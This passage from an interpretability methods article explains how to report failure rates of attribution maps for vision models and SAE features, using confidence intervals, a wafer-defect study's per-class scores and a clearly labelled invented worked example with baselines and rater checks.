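$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 .$$

With $\hat p = 0.14$ and $n = 100$, this gives the interval mentioned earlier, 8.5% to 22%. The true share could be one feature in twelve or more than one in five, and that difference matters when deciding whether activation maps are good enough. Checking 400 features and flagging 56 would narrow the interval to about 11% to 18%. Halving the width takes about four times as many features, because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

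The formula accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the sample is random and the judgements are correct, and a larger sample doesn't help if either assumption is false. If a reviewer wrongly flags one feature in ten, checking 4,000 features gives a precise estimate but doesn't remove the bias from those errors.

It also assumes that the observations are independent. Jia and colleagues computed an interval of 0.192 to 0.231 for the ViT's deletion AUC from 594 measurements, but those came from only three trained copies of the model. They warn that the interval describes the images they tested, not what another training run would give. One of the three copies averaged 0.188, just outside the interval, though that average is less certain because it uses only a third of the images.

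### What an average hides

The wafer study also shows that heatmaps can score well on average yet fail completely in one group. Jia and colleagues measured each heatmap's stability by slightly rotating or shifting the image or adding a little noise, recomputing the map, and taking the cosine similarity between the two maps. By this measure, the maps for the convolutional network DenseNet121 with Grad-CAM looked excellent overall, with a median of about 0.99, the highest of the four models, and a mean of 0.891.

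But some scores were close to zero, mostly for wafers in the "None" class, which have no defect pattern. Grad-CAM often returned an all-zero map for these images. This fits the averages. If nine maps in ten scored 0.99 and one in ten scored 0, the median would be 0.99 and the mean 0.891. The median would stay at 0.99 even if four maps in ten were blank. The problem wouldn't be visible in a gallery either, since a researcher is unlikely to choose a blank map to illustrate a method.

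Breaking the deletion scores down by class shows how much they vary (lower is better):

| | None | Edge-ring | Centre | Near-full | All nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.873 | 0.641 | 0.476 | 0.151 | 0.525 |
| ViT, attention rollout | 0.593 | 0.094 | 0.073 | 0.189 | 0.211 |

The ViT's maps have the better average, but DenseNet121's are better on "near-full" wafers, where defects cover almost everything. The averages also depend on how many images come from each class. The test used equal numbers, so "None" made up 11% of the images, although it makes up about 85% of the labelled wafers. If "None" were weighted by its real share and the other eight classes equally, DenseNet121's average would rise from 0.525 to about 0.81 and the ViT's from 0.211 to about 0.53. Equal weighting is useful for judging the maps across every type of defect, while the real shares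 show how they do on a typical wafer.

The high scores for "None" may not be entirely due to poor maps. A model may keep predicting "None" whichever pixels are removed, because the images contain no defect. Removing pixels in random order and scoring each class separately would show how much of the score comes from the class itself. Jia and colleagues pooled all the classes in their random control, and the Grad-CAM maps for the two convolutional networks did about as well as random pixels.

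These maps are for class predictions, so the rates don't apply to SAE features. But an average over a dictionary could also obscure a group of features for which the attribution method fails, such as class-token features.

### A reporting protocol, worked on an invented sample

The numbers in this part are invented. A team wants to know how often AttnLRP maps fail for patch-token features at layers 4, 8 and 11 of a 12-layer CLIP model with 196 patches.

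The team first decides what counts as one case. It uses one feature on one image, with the activation at the feature's strongest token as the target, and takes 240 features with one image each. It could have taken 24 features with ten images each, but maps for the same feature probably tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between such cases is $\rho$ and each feature has $m$ images, $n$ cases are worth about

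$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten images per feature and a correlation of 0.5, the 240 cases would be worth only about 44.

The team then draws 80 features at random from each layer, among those that ever activate. (The three layers have equal numbers of such features; otherwise, the overall rate would need to weight the layers.) For each feature, the team ranks the images that activate it and divides them into quarters by strength. In each layer, 20 features get a random image from their strongest quarter, 20 from the next, and so on. This draw gives a rare feature as much weight as a common one. A team that wanted to know how well maps work on the features active in a typical image should instead draw an image, then a token, then one of that token's active features.

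Before computing any maps, the team writes down its criterion. The team will replace the 20 highest-ranked patches with blur and, separately, with grey. The map passes if the activation falls by at least half with both fills, and fails if this happens with neither. If the fills disagree, the case is undecided. An all-zero map counts as a failure because it ranks nothing. The criterion tests only whether the patches are necessary, so a fuller study would add an insertion criterion.

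| Group | Cases | Pass | Undecided | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 80 | 68 | 4 | 8 |
| Layer 8 | 80 | 56 | 8 | 16 |
| Layer 11 | 80 | 32 | 12 | 36 |
| Strongest quarter of activations | 60 | 52 | 2 | 6 |
| Second quarter | 60 | 44 | 4 | 12 |
| Third quarter | 60 | 34 | 8 | 18 |
| Weakest quarter | 60 | 26 | 10 | 24 |
| **All** | **240** | **156** | **24** | **60** |

The failure rate is 60 of 240, or 25%, with an interval of 20% to 31%. If all the undecided cases were failures, it would be 35%, with an interval of 29% to 41%. The team reports both rates. Dropping the undecided cases would give a single rate of 28%, but readers would not see that one result in ten depended on the fill.

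Failure rates broken down by activation strength are more useful than the overall rate. At layer 11, 45% of the maps fail, with an interval of 35% to 56%. Only 10% fail in the quarter of images with the strongest activations, so a gallery of strongly activating images would have made the method look much better than it is.

The report should also list any cases that the team leaves out and explain why. For example, when one training run of their Swin model broke down at the start, Jia and colleagues replaced it with a run from another random seed and recorded the change.

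The failure rate also needs a comparison, so the team repeats the test on the same cases with two simple baselines. Twenty random patches fail in 216 cases, or 90%, which shows that the criterion is hard to pass by accident. The activation map fails in 72 cases, or 30%. AttnLRP's failure rate is 5 percentage points lower than the activation map's, but the interval for the difference is about −1 to 11 points, because AttnLRP passed only 30 of the 48 cases where exactly one of the two maps failed. The invented study hasn't shown that AttnLRP beats the activation map, which takes far less compute, and a gallery of AttnLRP's 156 successes would have given readers no reason to question whether it does.

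Human raters are useful for a different question, whether the marked region shows something that fits the feature's other images. Two people answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell" for each map, without knowing which method made it or whether it passed. The first gives 150, 54 and 36 of these answers, and the second 156, 54 and 30. They agree on 184 of the 240 maps, or 77%. With those totals they would agree on about 48% by chance, so the team also reports Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

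$$\kappa = \frac{0.77 - 0.48}{1 - 0.48} \approx 0.56 .$$

The agreement is moderate, and the team should publish it along with the raters' first answers, before any discussion.

Raters can agree without being able to tell a good map from a bad one, so the team mixes in 60 decoys, each showing the map of a different feature active on the same image. When EleutherAI asked a language model to judge whether the marked words in a text were the ones that activated a feature, the model did well on correctly marked texts but failed badly when the marks were on random words. In the invented study, both raters say "yes" to 21 of the 60 decoys (35%) and 132 of the 240 real maps (55%), so their approval is only weak evidence that a map belongs to its feature. Of the 132 real maps that both approved, 24 (18%) failed the intervention test, meaning that they did not mark patches the feature needed.

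The main figure shows twelve cases drawn at random from the 240. On average, such a draw includes about eight passes, one undecided case and three failures. All the maps use the same colour scale, as a share of the feature's activation, and each appears beside the original image, with no overlay. The team can still show its favourite examples in a separate figure, with a note on how it chose them. It puts all 60 failures in a supplement, sorted by layer, so that readers can look for what they have in common.
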